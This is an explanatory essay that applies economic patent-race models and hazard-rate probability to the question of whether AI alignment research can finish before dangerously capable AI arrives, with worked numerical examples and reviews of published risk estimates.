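# Patent-race models applied to alignment research and its deadline

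## What a patent race is and how an alignment deadline resembles one

A patent race is a contest in which the first to make a discovery takes all or most of the reward. Economists have modelled such contests mathematically since the 1970s, chiefly to work out how much rivals will spend on research and how soon the discovery will come. Some of the same mathematics applies to alignment research, which aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. AI may become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the research would need to succeed before then. Neither the date of that deadline nor the date when the research will succeed is known.

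In an ordinary patent race, a few firms want the same invention, and each pays researchers to look for it. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a firm that spends heavily can still lose to a luckier rival. The first firm to succeed wins the prize, often a patent. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the sequencing of the human genome as an example. The Human Genome Project, a public effort, had aimed to finish in 2005. After a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged it in 1998, the Project moved its target to 2003 and sped up its work. Celera completed a draft in 2000 and, according to Doraszelski, won the race.

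*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) presents a formal model of a patent race, building on the founding models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz. Several identical firms each choose a rate of research at every moment. The first to succeed receives the innovator's payoff, a firm that only imitates receives less or nothing, and no firm recovers what it has spent. If a firm doubles its rate of research, it doubles its chance of success in the next instant but quadruples its running cost. Reinganum holds the present value of the prize constant over time, so the reason to pay for faster research is the possibility that a rival will succeed first.

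### Hazard rates

The *hazard rate* of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of rules for slowing AI development, gives an example in which the hazard rate stays at 0.01 a month for a year. The twelve monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the hazard in a later month matters only if the event has not already happened.

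More generally, write *T* for the uncertain date of the event and *H*(*t*) for the hazard accumulated from the start up to time *t*. Then

Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−*H*(*t*)).

When the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the accumulated hazard is simply *ht*, and the date follows the *exponential distribution*:

Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−*ht*).

The average wait is then 1/*h*, so a constant hazard of 0.01 a month means an average wait of 100 months.

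Research with a constant hazard rate is *memoryless*, so a team that has searched for ten years without success has the same expected wait ahead of it as a team that starts today. In cumulative research, past work raises the present hazard rate, so one team can pull ahead of another. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues considered this possibility essential to a true race.

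### Two races

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The *alignment date* is the uncertain date at which alignment research has produced what it takes to make dangerously capable AI safe. The *capability date* is the uncertain date at which dangerously capable AI arrives, and it is the deadline for alignment research. In the simplest version of the problem, the outcome depends only on which date comes first. If alignment is a month late, the world has a dangerous system that nobody knows how to make safe, even though the research nearly succeeded. Similarly, a firm that finishes a patent race a day behind its rival does not get the patent.

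The motives differ from those in a patent race. Nobody wins a prize because capability "beat" alignment, and often the same labs do both kinds of work. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab gives half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models and also studies how to align them. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes slowing capability development to give alignment research more time, whereas a contestant in a patent race would not normally slow down to let a rival finish. In Amodei's view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

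Only part of the theory of patent races applies directly to alignment research. The part about chance, which covers how likely one uncertain date is to come before another, applies regardless of anyone's motives. The rest is about strategy, such as how much more a firm spends when its rival spends more. It doesn't apply directly because the capability date is not a competitor that can set a budget or make plans.

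Reinganum's model already contains a deadline, called "Doomsday". A firm that has not succeeded by then concludes that the invention is infeasible and gives up. Every firm knows this date in advance and none can change it, whereas the capability date is uncertain and the labs change it all the time.

They do so because of a second race, in which they compete with one another for customers and technical leadership. This race has real rivals and a real prize, so the strategic part of the theory applies to it, and it sets the deadline for the first race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how far the second race might move that deadline. The model follows labs through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, an input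 Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model yields a period of 69 months if a common rule sets the share of computing power each lab gives to capability research, and sets it to serve the labs' joint interest. Neither figure is a forecast, but a difference of more than four years would matter a great deal to anyone doing alignment research.

Competition can also slow alignment work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers hurry, AI systems at each level of capability have less time to contribute to safety research before stronger systems replace them. Fierce competition also draws human and AI labour away from safety. So a change in the second race may shift both dates in the first.

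A single model can include both races and still keep them distinct. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms race each other by choosing how fast to advance their capabilities, while a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Neither firm's choices affect the threshold, which is a considerable simplification because the same labs do much of the alignment research.

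### Which assumptions fit

According to Reinganum's survey of the field, *The Timing of Innovation* (1989), the basic models assume that firms are alike, research is costly, and the first to invent takes the whole reward. Other assumptions are easier to overlook. In Reinganum's 1982 model, for instance, each firm keeps its findings private, and all of them stop spending as soon as one succeeds, which makes sense only if they can all tell that it has. The table compares five standard assumptions with each of the two AI races.

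| Assumption | Patent race | Alignment research against the capability date | AI labs against one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goal | All the firms want the same invention | **Different.** One kind of research seeks safety, the other capability | **Similar.** Every lab wants the most capable system |
| Independent efforts | Each firm does its own research and keeps the findings private | **Different.** The same labs and the same chips often serve both | **Doubtful.** Labs keep some findings private and publish others |
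| Known solvability | The invention is possible, and only its date is uncertain | **Doubtful.** Researchers disagree about whether alignment has a general solution | **Similar.** Labs expect more capable systems and disagree about when |
| Visible success | Everyone can see who has succeeded, and when | **Doubtful.** Tests of alignment exist but are imperfect | **Doubtful.** A lab can keep its strongest models hidden for a time |
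| Private loss to the loser | A losing firm forfeits its own research spending | **Different.** If alignment is late, the loss falls on everyone | **Different.** A catastrophe at one lab destroys every lab's payoff |

Two of the doubtful entries, solvability and visible success in alignment research, bear on whether an alignment date exists at all. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment has no stable target because human values conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. Großmann also argues that even for a fixed target, no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet it in every situation it may encounter. The mathematical results behind this claim concern worst cases, and Großmann grants that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. If the general claim is right,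 alignment research may keep reducing the danger for as long as people build AI, without ever being finished.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike wrote that the problem increasingly looks solvable. The best available measure of progress was automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike called it very imperfect, and expected many current methods to work less well once people can no longer understand what the models are doing. But Leike thought it would be enough to build a model that is as good as its makers at alignment research and trustworthy enough to be left to do it, which is a nearer goal than aligning a vastly superhuman system. The alignment date depends on what people think alignment requires, so two people who agree about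 every experiment so far could still place it years apart.

### A running example

Suppose the expected time from today is 6 years to the alignment date and 3 years to the capability date. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either quantity.

Putting alignment second reflects a common worry. In arguing for a slowdown, Amodei assumes that alignment research could use more time than it will get. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, is more pessimistic in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland does not think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and believes many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The example is not meant to show how large the shortfall is.

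An expected time is an average, and the actual time can be far from it. If both hazard rates are constant, they are 1/6 a year for alignment and 1/3 a year for capability. Capability then has an even chance of arriving within about 2.1 years and a 14 percent chance of taking more than 6 years. At these rates, alignment has a one-in-three chance of coming first, even though its expected time is longer.

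To build a model from these two averages, someone has to decide how research progresses, what counts as success and where the deadline comes from. There are nine such choices. The first six concern the race against a capability date that is taken largely as given, and the last three add competition between labs.

1. Give both dates constant hazard rates, and calculate the chance that alignment comes first.
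2. Let research progress accumulate. Alignment might need a set amount of work, or several steps in a fixed order, and a head start may then be worth more than it would be in memoryless research.
3. Treat the difficulty of alignment as unknown, so that each year without success is also evidence about how hard the problem is.
4. Decide when to spend research effort: now, or closer to the deadline, when there are more capable systems to study.
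5. Let the two kinds of research affect each other. Alignment work can speed up capability, and more capable AI can help with alignment.
6. Replace the finish line with a risk that falls gradually as safety knowledge grows.
7. Derive the capability date from competition between labs instead of assuming it.
8. Let each lab trade safety for speed.
9. Let labs observe one another, and see whether they can slow down together.

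## Start with constant discovery rates

The simplest version of the race assumes constant hazard rates of *a* per year for alignment and *c* per year for capability. It also treats the two discovery dates as independent, so learning about one wouldn't help predict the other. This second assumption is doubtful, but it simplifies the mathematics.

### The chance that alignment comes first

Alignment comes first if there is some time *t* at which neither date has arrived and alignment research then succeeds. The chance that the research is still unfinished at time *t* is e^(−*at*), and the chance that dangerously capable AI has not arrived is e^(−*ct*). Because the dates are independent, the chance that both statements hold is the product:

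Pr(neither by *t*) = e^(−*at*) · e^(−*ct*) = e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*).

If neither date has arrived by *t*, alignment succeeds within the next short interval d*t* with probability *a* d*t*. Multiplying the two gives the chance that alignment wins the race in that particular interval, and adding up all the intervals from today onwards gives the chance that it wins at all:

Pr(alignment first) = ∫₀^∞ *a* e^(−(*a*+*c*)*t*) d*t* = *a*/(*a* + *c*).

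With several firms in a patent race, each firm's chance of winning is its own hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. This is a standard theorem, which appears for example in *Exponential Distribution and Poisson Processes*, a summary of lectures Sheldon Jacobson gave at the University of Illinois in 2021. It applies unchanged to the race between alignment research and its deadline.

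In the running example, the formula gives (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3), or 33.3 percent. Using the expected times gives the same answer, 3/(3 + 6). The average wait until the first of the two dates is 1/(*a* + *c*), or only 2 years.

The odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates. A tool that doubled the speed of both kinds of research would end the race sooner without changing the odds. Doubling the rate for alignment or halving the rate for capability would give alignment an even chance.

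If research effort works as it does in Reinganum's model, increasing it by 10 percent raises *a* by 10 percent and costs 21 percent more. This adds 2.2 percentage points to the chance that alignment comes first. Lowering the capability rate by 10 percent adds 2.4 points. The slowdown does slightly better only because dividing the ratio of *a* to the capability rate by 0.9 raises it more than multiplying it by 1.1 does.

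### What a head start adds

Now suppose alignment research has a head start of *d* years, during which the capability date cannot arrive. A pause in capability research would have this effect if everyone kept to it and alignment research continued.

There are two ways for alignment to come first. It may succeed during the head start, which has probability 1 − e^(−*ad*). Otherwise, with probability e^(−*ad*), the head start runs out and the ordinary race begins, which alignment wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *c*). Together these give

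Pr(alignment first) = 1 − e^(−*ad*) + e^(−*ad*) · *a*/(*a* + *c*) = 1 − e^(−*ad*) · *c*/(*a* + *c*).

In the running example, a one-year head start gives research a 15.4 percent chance of succeeding during that year. In the other 84.6 percent of cases, it still has a one-in-three chance of succeeding before the deadline, which adds 28.2 percentage points for a total of 43.6 percent.

| Change to the running example | Chance that alignment comes first | Gain in percentage points |
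|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | – |
| Alignment rate 10 percent higher | 35.5% | 2.2 |
| Capability rate 10 percent lower | 35.7% | 2.4 |
| Head start of one month | 34.3% | 0.9 |
| Head start of one year | 43.6% | 10.2 |

(The gains come from unrounded figures, so they can differ by a tenth from the gaps between the percentages.)

The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore matter a good deal here if it were a true head start. Two years would bring the chance to 52.2 percent.

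The effect of a delay depends on its form as well as its length. Cutting the capability rate by 10 percent moves the expected capability date from 3 years to 3 years and 4 months. A guaranteed four-month head start for alignment moves it by the same amount, but raises the chance that alignment comes first by 3.6 percentage points instead of 2.4. A lower rate lengthens every possible wait in proportion, so most of the added time goes to cases in which capability would have arrived late anyway. If capability was going to arrive next month, a 10 percent slowdown delays it by a few days, while the head start delays it by four months.

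### No credit for past research

In the running example, without a head start, there is about a 61 percent chance that neither date arrives within a year, a 13 percent chance that alignment comes first within the year, and a 26 percent chance that capability does. If neither date arrives, anyone who recalculates after the year will use the same *a* and *c*, so the chance that alignment comes first is again 33.3 percent.

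The same thing happens when a head start runs out, because a head start helps only through the chance of finishing during it. At the beginning of a one-year head start, the chance of success is 43.6 percent. If the year ends without success, the chance falls back to 33.3 percent, the same as if nobody had done any research that year.

In this model, past work that hasn't produced a discovery gives no head start, because research is either finished or exactly where it was at the start. Future research still matters. If all alignment work stopped for a year while capability research continued, the chance would fall to 23.9 percent, because the dangerous system might arrive before work resumed.

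The economists who built memoryless patent races found this property awkward. Doraszelski writes that in such races "there is no value to knowledge". The firms in Reinganum's model do accumulate knowledge, but in equilibrium each firm's rate of research depends only on the date, not on how much it or its rivals have learned. Reinganum noted that this result would not generalise to other probability distributions. Fudenberg and colleagues also pointed out that, as a consequence, it makes no difference whether firms commit to a spending plan at the outset or revise it along the way.

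Assuming a constant discovery rate in a patent race mainly weakens the model's account of how rivals react to one another. The problem is more basic for alignment research, because much of the debate over whether alignment will be ready in time is about how far the research has already come.

### When a constant rate is a fair picture

A constant rate fits best if alignment depends on one missing idea and nobody knows where to look for it. Reinganum describes the assumption as an extremely "diffuse" prior belief, under which each new piece of knowledge is equally likely to be the one that brings success.

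Even in a search for one idea, though, past failures can change the chance of success. When someone tries the keys on a ring of ten one by one, each failure makes the next key more likely to work. The search is roughly memoryless only if the ring is so large that the keys already tried hardly matter.

Mathematical conjectures are perhaps the nearest thing to a test of a constant discovery rate, since a conjecture can stay open for decades until somebody finds the right argument. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, traced 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years, described most of them reasonably well. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a similar study for the research group AI Impacts in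 2020, also found a close fit to an exponential curve, but at a lower rate. The half-life was 117 years, which implies an average wait of about 169 years.

This is weaker support for a constant rate than it looks. Hisano and Sornette tried three other distributions, none of them memoryless, and found no significant difference in fit. The number of mathematicians also grew roughly exponentially over the period, which they think essentially hides the true distribution. And the list probably leaves out many conjectures proved within a few years, before they could become famous.

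Hisano and Sornette also used their estimate to make a forecast, which shows how easily people go back to counting past work as progress toward a solution. They gave a 41 percent chance that the P versus NP problem, a question about which computations are feasible, would be solved by 2024, and said they had allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians. A constant rate of 0.01 a year also gives 41 percent, but only over the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012 most of those years had passed without a proof, and the same rate gives 11 percent for the 12 that remained.

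We also can't expect the rate to stay where it was. Google DeepMind began trying to solve mathematical problems with AI in 2018, but this remained a niche activity for years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025. In the later First Proof test, AI models solved more than half of a set of research-level problems, with varying degrees of autonomy. A hazard rate estimated from four centuries of human work is therefore a poor guide to how long a conjecture will stay open now. If alignment research can use the same tools, a constant *a* is equally hard to defend.

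The constant rate fails in a different way when research is cumulative, which Doraszelski describes as researchers needing intermediate results to make the discovery. Slow experiments have a similar effect. In Doraszelski's example, a laboratory grows cultures of bacteria, and the chance of a discovery this month depends on how many cultures the researchers started in earlier months. Both descriptions fit much alignment work, in which people build tests, use them to evaluate training methods, and may wait weeks for a training run to finish.

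People in the field talk as though progress accumulates. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, some researchers now think they are most of the way to solving alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. *How hard a problem is alignment*, also from 2026, treats alignment as an amount of work, comparable to the work that made steam engines safe, and concludes that people will very likely not finish in time. These views differ on how much work remains, and a memoryless model can't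 represent that disagreement because it has no such quantity.

### Races inside estimates of AI risk

*Safety timelines* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Apart Research, estimates risk from a race between alignment and AI, although without constant hazard rates. Few of the fourteen people at a meeting in London had ever considered when alignment would be solved, and the latest date among those few was 2037. Apart Research assumed a bell curve centred on that year with a standard deviation of 10 years. It then compared random draws from the curve with draws from a forecast on the site Metaculus for when a weak form of artificial general intelligence would arrive. Alignment came first in 58.7 percent of the comparisons.

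Apart Research offered the bell curve only as an illustration, and it should be treated as one. About 7 percent of the curve lies before 2022, even though nobody had solved alignment by then. One commenter proposed replacing such guesses with a base rate, based on records of how long comparable research projects had taken. Apart Research also averaged 24 researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and others objected to this. Two of the researchers said that Apart Research had taken their figures from much narrower claims, and it agreed to correct them.

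A modeller with experience in health economics took the idea further in an essay for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The essay starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on the risk from power-seeking AI, which lists six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe to happen. Carlsmith gives each condition a probability and multiplies the six. The calculation includes no dates, so it cannot represent whether alignment arrives in time or a little too late.

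The essay keeps Carlsmith's chain of conditions but makes each step take time. Three outcomes race against one another: a catastrophe from AI that nobody controls, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war. A simulation runs the race thousands of times and records which outcome arrives first. It draws the dates at random from the modeller's 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. It keeps the probabilities of the steps fixed at the survey averages, so any change in the result must come from the timing. It also assumes that someone builds the relevant AI before 2070.

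With the race included, the risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, or by about a third. It fell for the same reason that alignment has a one-in-three chance in the running example. About a fifth of the responses put alignment before the catastrophe, even though the median respondent expected alignment in 2060 and a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057. A simulation that draws from all the responses counts those cases, while a comparison of the medians misses them. Not all of the fall is good news, because in some simulated races an unrelated catastrophe happened first.

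Delay helps far less in this simulation than in the running example. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, and each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by only about 0.1 percentage points, though the modeller had limited confidence in that figure. Two assumptions explain much of the difference. In most of the simulated histories, AI causes no catastrophe even if alignment comes late, so there are few catastrophes for delay to prevent. The respondents also expected alignment to take decades, rather than the six years in the running example.

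Readers raised only slight objections to the race itself. One commenter complained that the essay stretched the term "s-risk", which normally refers to suffering on a vast scale, to cover any permanent totalitarian state. A commenter on a companion essay by the same modeller made a more serious criticism, arguing that a calculation that requires many separate things to go wrong will give badly biased results compared with one that considers a broader range of models. The modeller agreed that this deserved investigation but thought it would need another essay. The criticism also applies to the race, since uncontrolled AI must still meet every one of Carlsmith's conditions before it causes a catastrophe. The race essay acknowledges that one could equally treat catastrophe as the default and list what must go right to avoid it.

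Another weakness of the essay's model, shared with the formula *a*/(*a* + *c*), is that alignment arrives in a single step that reduces the risk from uncontrolled AI to zero. The modeller acknowledged that alignment will probably not happen this way, and that a lack of money or expertise might hold the research back more than a lack of time. In an exploratory version, researchers could also succeed by developing a test that reveals whether an AI system is aligned before anyone exposes it to high-risk situations. Adding this partial success shifted a significant share of the probability from catastrophe to alignment. The modeller guessed that a plausible account of alignment in several steps might halve the estimated risk again.

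## Let research progress accumulate

The simplest way to give past research some credit is to divide alignment into *k* stages that researchers must complete in order, each with its own constant hazard rate. One stage might be finding a workable training method, and the next testing it on large models. For a fair comparison with the memoryless model, the expected time to the alignment date should stay at 1/*a* years. Each stage then takes 1/(*ka*) years on average, so its hazard rate is *ka*. With ten stages, each one takes about seven months on average in the running example.

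The alignment date now follows the *Erlang distribution*:

Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − Σₙ e^(−*kat*) (*kat*)ⁿ/*n*!, where *n* runs from 0 to *k* − 1.

Each term in the sum is the chance that researchers have passed exactly *n* stages by time *t*, too few to finish. Adding stages makes the total time more predictable, because slow and quick stages partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the alignment date is 6 years with one stage, 4.2 years with two and 1.9 years with ten.

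### From a few stages to a fixed amount of work

Suppose the capability date is still memoryless, with hazard rate *c*. During the first stage, research with a hazard rate of *ka* races against a deadline with a hazard rate of *c*, and it wins with probability *ka*/(*ka* + *c*). If it wins, the second stage begins against a deadline that is no closer than before, so the chance is the same again. Alignment comes first only if research wins all *k* of these small races:

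Pr(alignment first) = (*ka*/(*ka* + *c*))^*k*.

In the running example, the chance of solving alignment before the deadline is 33.3 percent if the research has one stage, 25 percent if it has two and 16.2 percent if it has ten, although the expected alignment date is 6 years away in every case.

As the number of stages grows, the formula approaches e^(−*c*/*a*), or 13.5 percent. In this limit the work requirement is fixed, and alignment takes exactly 1/*a* years (here, 6) at the present pace. The deadline gives the same figure directly, since the probability that a memoryless capability date is more than 6 years away is e^(−6/3).

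Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar limit for AI capability. In their model, improvements arrive at random and each multiplies AI capability. As the improvements become smaller and more frequent, the possible dates for reaching any given level converge on a single date. They also note that what counts as one "idea" is a modelling choice, and that combining several memoryless steps into one generally produces a step that is not memoryless.

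For alignment, it is therefore better to choose *k* to match how predictable the work is, since counting milestones in a research plan can't determine it. The standard deviation is the mean divided by the square root of *k*, so someone who expects alignment to take six years, give or take two, should use about nine stages. That spread covers only luck in the research, and uncertainty about how much work there is would widen it.

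Completed stages now count as progress. With ten stages, each one finished before the deadline multiplies the chance of success by 1.2, so the chance is about 40 percent when five stages remain and 83 percent when one remains. Research within a stage is still memoryless, though. Doraszelski criticizes staged patent races for this and proposes a formula in which knowledge counts all the time.

### A hazard rate that rises with knowledge

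Doraszelski's formula for the hazard rate of discovery is

*h* = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*.

Here *u* is the current rate of research effort and *z* is the stock of knowledge from past effort. The coefficient *λ* measures how much current effort contributes directly to discovery, and *γ* measures how much accumulated knowledge contributes. The exponent *ψ* determines how much each unit of knowledge adds to the hazard rate as the stock grows. If *ψ* is 1, every unit adds the same amount. If it is below 1, each unit adds less than the one before, and if it is above 1, each adds more.

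Knowledge itself changes according to

d*z*/d*t* = *u* − *δz*,

where *δ* is the rate at which an organisation loses what it knows, for instance because experienced people leave. Setting *γ* to zero removes the influence of past research and brings back the memoryless model. Fudenberg and colleagues also let the hazard rate rise with experience, in a model of rival firms where experience is simply the time a firm has spent on research.

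The simplest cumulative case has steady effort, no forgetting and no direct contribution from present effort, with *ψ* equal to 1. The hazard rate then starts at zero and rises linearly. To keep the expected alignment date at 6 years, it must rise by about 0.044 each year, reaching 0.26 per year at the end of year six. Alignment then has a 21 percent chance of coming before the memoryless capability date. If neither date has arrived after a year, that chance rises to 27.5 percent, because the year's research has permanently raised the hazard rate.

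Forgetting limits this effect. With steady effort, knowledge levels off at *u*/*δ*, where new learning only replaces what the organisation loses. The hazard rate then stops rising, and research becomes nearly memoryless again. A field with high staff turnover could work for many years with roughly the same chance of a breakthrough each year.

The formula also describes slow experiments, if *z* is the number of experiments still running and *δ* is the rate at which their results come in. A laboratory that stops launching experiments can still make a discovery from the ones in progress, so a pause in alignment research would do its damage gradually. A new laboratory that starts only a few experiments at a time has little chance of success at first, because few are running yet.

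### The same average can give different chances

It may seem odd that more predictable research does worse in the running example. The reason is that early success helps more than late success hurts. If alignment arrives at date *t*, it is in time with probability e^(−*ct*), so the overall chance is the average of e^(−*ct*) over all the possible alignment dates. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, which makes it convex. *Jensen's inequality* says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

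E[e^(−*cT*)] ≥ e^(−*c*E[*T*]).

The right-hand side is the chance under fixed work. Uncertainty about *T* that leaves the average of *T* unchanged can only raise the chance above that level.

Suppose researchers can choose between a plan that takes exactly 6 years and a gamble that takes either 2 years or 10, with equal probability. The 6-year plan succeeds 13.5 percent of the time. The gamble succeeds 51.3 percent of the time if it takes 2 years and 3.6 percent if it takes 10, for an average of 27.5 percent. Finishing four years sooner raises the chance of success far more than finishing four years later lowers it, because the deadline has usually passed by year six.

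This result depends on the deadline. If everyone knew exactly when dangerously capable AI would arrive, the sure plan would always succeed with 8 years left and always fail with 3, while the gamble would succeed half the time in either case. The table gives the chances for each kind of research, with the expected time to the alignment date held at 6 years.

| How alignment research progresses | Memoryless capability date, expected in 3 years | Capability date known to be year 3 | Capability date known to be year 8 |
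|---|---|---|---|
| One stage (memoryless) | 33.3% | 39.3% | 73.6% |
| Two stages | 25.0% | 26.4% | 74.5% |
| Hazard rate rising in a straight line | 21.0% | 17.8% | 75.2% |
| Ten stages | 16.2% | 3.2% | 85.5% |
| Fixed work | 13.5% | 0% | 100% |

The ranking in the last column is the reverse of the ranking in the other two. Roughly, unpredictable research helps when alignment is behind schedule and hurts when it is ahead. With a memoryless deadline it always helps, because such a deadline is more likely to fall right now than at any later moment, so any plan that takes time is in that sense already behind schedule.

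Capability research accumulates too, so the capability date may be more predictable than a memoryless one. Suppose both kinds of research have ten stages, with the same expected times as before, 6 years for alignment and 3 for capability. Each time a stage is completed, there is a one-in-three chance that it was alignment's, and alignment finishes all ten of its stages first only 6.5 percent of the time. Luck evens out over many stages, which makes the slower side less likely to win. The same calculation would describe two firms in a staged patent race if neither ever changed its effort.

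So two people can agree on both expected dates and still disagree by a factor of five about the chance of success, because one pictures a search for a missing idea and the other pictures a long programme of work on both sides.

### What a saved month is worth

Under fixed work, alignment has a definite finish date *D*, and it comes first if the capability date is later than *D*. Finishing earlier by a short time *s* makes a difference only if the capability date would have fallen between *D* − *s* and *D*. The gain is therefore approximately

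*s* · *f*(*D*),

where *f* is the probability density of the capability date, meaning the probability per year that it falls at a particular time as seen from today. In the running example, *f*(6) is (1/3)e^(−2), or 4.5 percentage points a year. A saved month is worth about 0.4 points.

A month's head start added 0.9 percentage points in the memoryless model, where the chance of success was already higher. In relative terms, the month raises the chance of success by about 2.8 percent in both models. How research progress accumulates hardly matters here because the deadline has a constant hazard rate. If all alignment research started a year late, the chance of success would fall by 28 percent in every row of the table's first column, since the world would have to get through one more year without dangerously capable AI.

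The models differ in whether a year of research that doesn't finish the job counts as progress. In the fixed-work model, a year of research leaves 5 years to go. If the capability date has not arrived by then, the chance of success rises from 13.5 to 18.9 percent. Without research that year, it would stay at 13.5 percent. In the memoryless model, the chance is 33.3 percent after a year of unsuccessful research, the same as after a year without research.

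A saved month can also add much more than 0.4 points, or nothing. If the capability date were certain to fall between year five and year seven, and equally likely to fall at any time in that period, a saved month would add 4.2 points. If it were certain to fall at year three, a saved month would add nothing, because the plan would still be two years and eleven months late.

Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, applies this reasoning to any plan for preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI) from destroying the world. The plan may take an uncertain time. Write *g*(*t*) for the probability density of its duration and *F*(*t*) for the probability that AGI would have destroyed the world by time *t* without the plan. Starting at time *s*₁ instead of a later time *s*₂ then lowers the risk by

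∫₀^∞ *g*(*t*) [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*.

The term in square brackets is the chance that disaster happens between the earlier finish date and the later one. The integral averages this chance over the plan's possible durations. As a rule of thumb, starting *n* years sooner lowers the risk by *f* · *n*, where *f* is the yearly probability of disaster around the time the plan would finish. Benson-Tilsen estimates the benefit at roughly *n*/3 to *n*/2 percentage points.

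One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is a plan to enhance human intelligence and then have the enhanced people work on alignment. They have no chance of solving the problem for the first 20 years after the enhancement method exists. They then have to pass ten stages that take an average of 2 years each, so the whole plan takes an expected 40 years. Meanwhile, AGI has a 5 percent chance of destroying the world each year. Starting in year 5 lowers the overall risk by 2.3 percentage points compared with starting in year 10, and by 4.2 compared with year 15. Starting in year 10 lowers it by 1.8 points compared with year 15, and by 3.2 compared with year 20. If the yearly risk is 3 percent, starting in year 10 instead of year 15 lowers the overall risk by 3.1 points.

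The gains are modest because, under the formula for staged research, each year of waiting multiplies the plan's chance of finishing in time by 0.95. A plan started today would have a 13.5 percent chance, which happens to match the figure for fixed work in the running example. The chance drops to 10.4 percent for a start in year 5 and 8.1 percent for a start in year 10. Each year gained lowers the risk by half a percentage point or less, compared with more than 5 points for the first year saved in the running example, where the capability date is much more likely to fall close to the finish.

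Benson-Tilsen assumes that the plan's progress and the arrival of disaster are independent, and that disaster is eventually certain without the plan. The figures would shrink in proportion to the chance that something else saves the world. They would also shrink if the enhanced people might never solve alignment, and Benson-Tilsen says the model is arguably optimistic because it makes success within 50 years very likely. It is also unclear whether anyone could bring such a plan forward by 5 or 10 years.

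### Work that must happen in order

Hiring more people can save a month only if they can divide the research between them. The memoryless model assumes that they can. Two independent teams, each with a hazard rate of *a*, have a combined rate of 2*a*, and a hundred teams have 100*a*. If the research takes a fixed amount of work, a second team that repeats the first team's six-year programme finishes at the same time, so hiring it saves no time.

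*A note about differential technological development* (2022) illustrates the problem with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year chunks, which can all be done at the same time if there are enough researchers. The remaining 100 consist of four 25-year chunks that nobody can shorten. These four can also run side by side, but alignment still takes at least 25 years, because each one takes that long despite being only 2.5 percent of the total work. If AGI is 26 years away, losing 2 of those years guarantees failure, even in exchange for completing all 900 person-years of divisible work.

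The general rule is *Amdahl's law*, which comes from computing and which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to teams of AI agents. If a share *s* of the work must happen in order, then *N* workers finish faster than one by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*),

and this factor never exceeds 1/*s*.

Suppose that in the running example the present workforce needs 6 years to finish a fixed amount of work, and half of that time goes to steps that must be done in sequence. With twice as many researchers, the divisible half takes 18 months instead of 3 years. The total falls to 4.5 years, and the chance of finishing before the memoryless capability date rises from 13.5 to 22.3 percent. With ten times as many researchers, the chance is 33.3 percent. Even an unlimited number can't finish in less than 3 years, which gives a 36.8 percent chance. If all the work were divisible, doubling the workforce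 would be enough to reach 36.8 percent.

Amdahl's law is optimistic in assuming that workers can cooperate without overhead. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites Brooks's law, under which adding people to a late project increases the communication burden with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty form 190.

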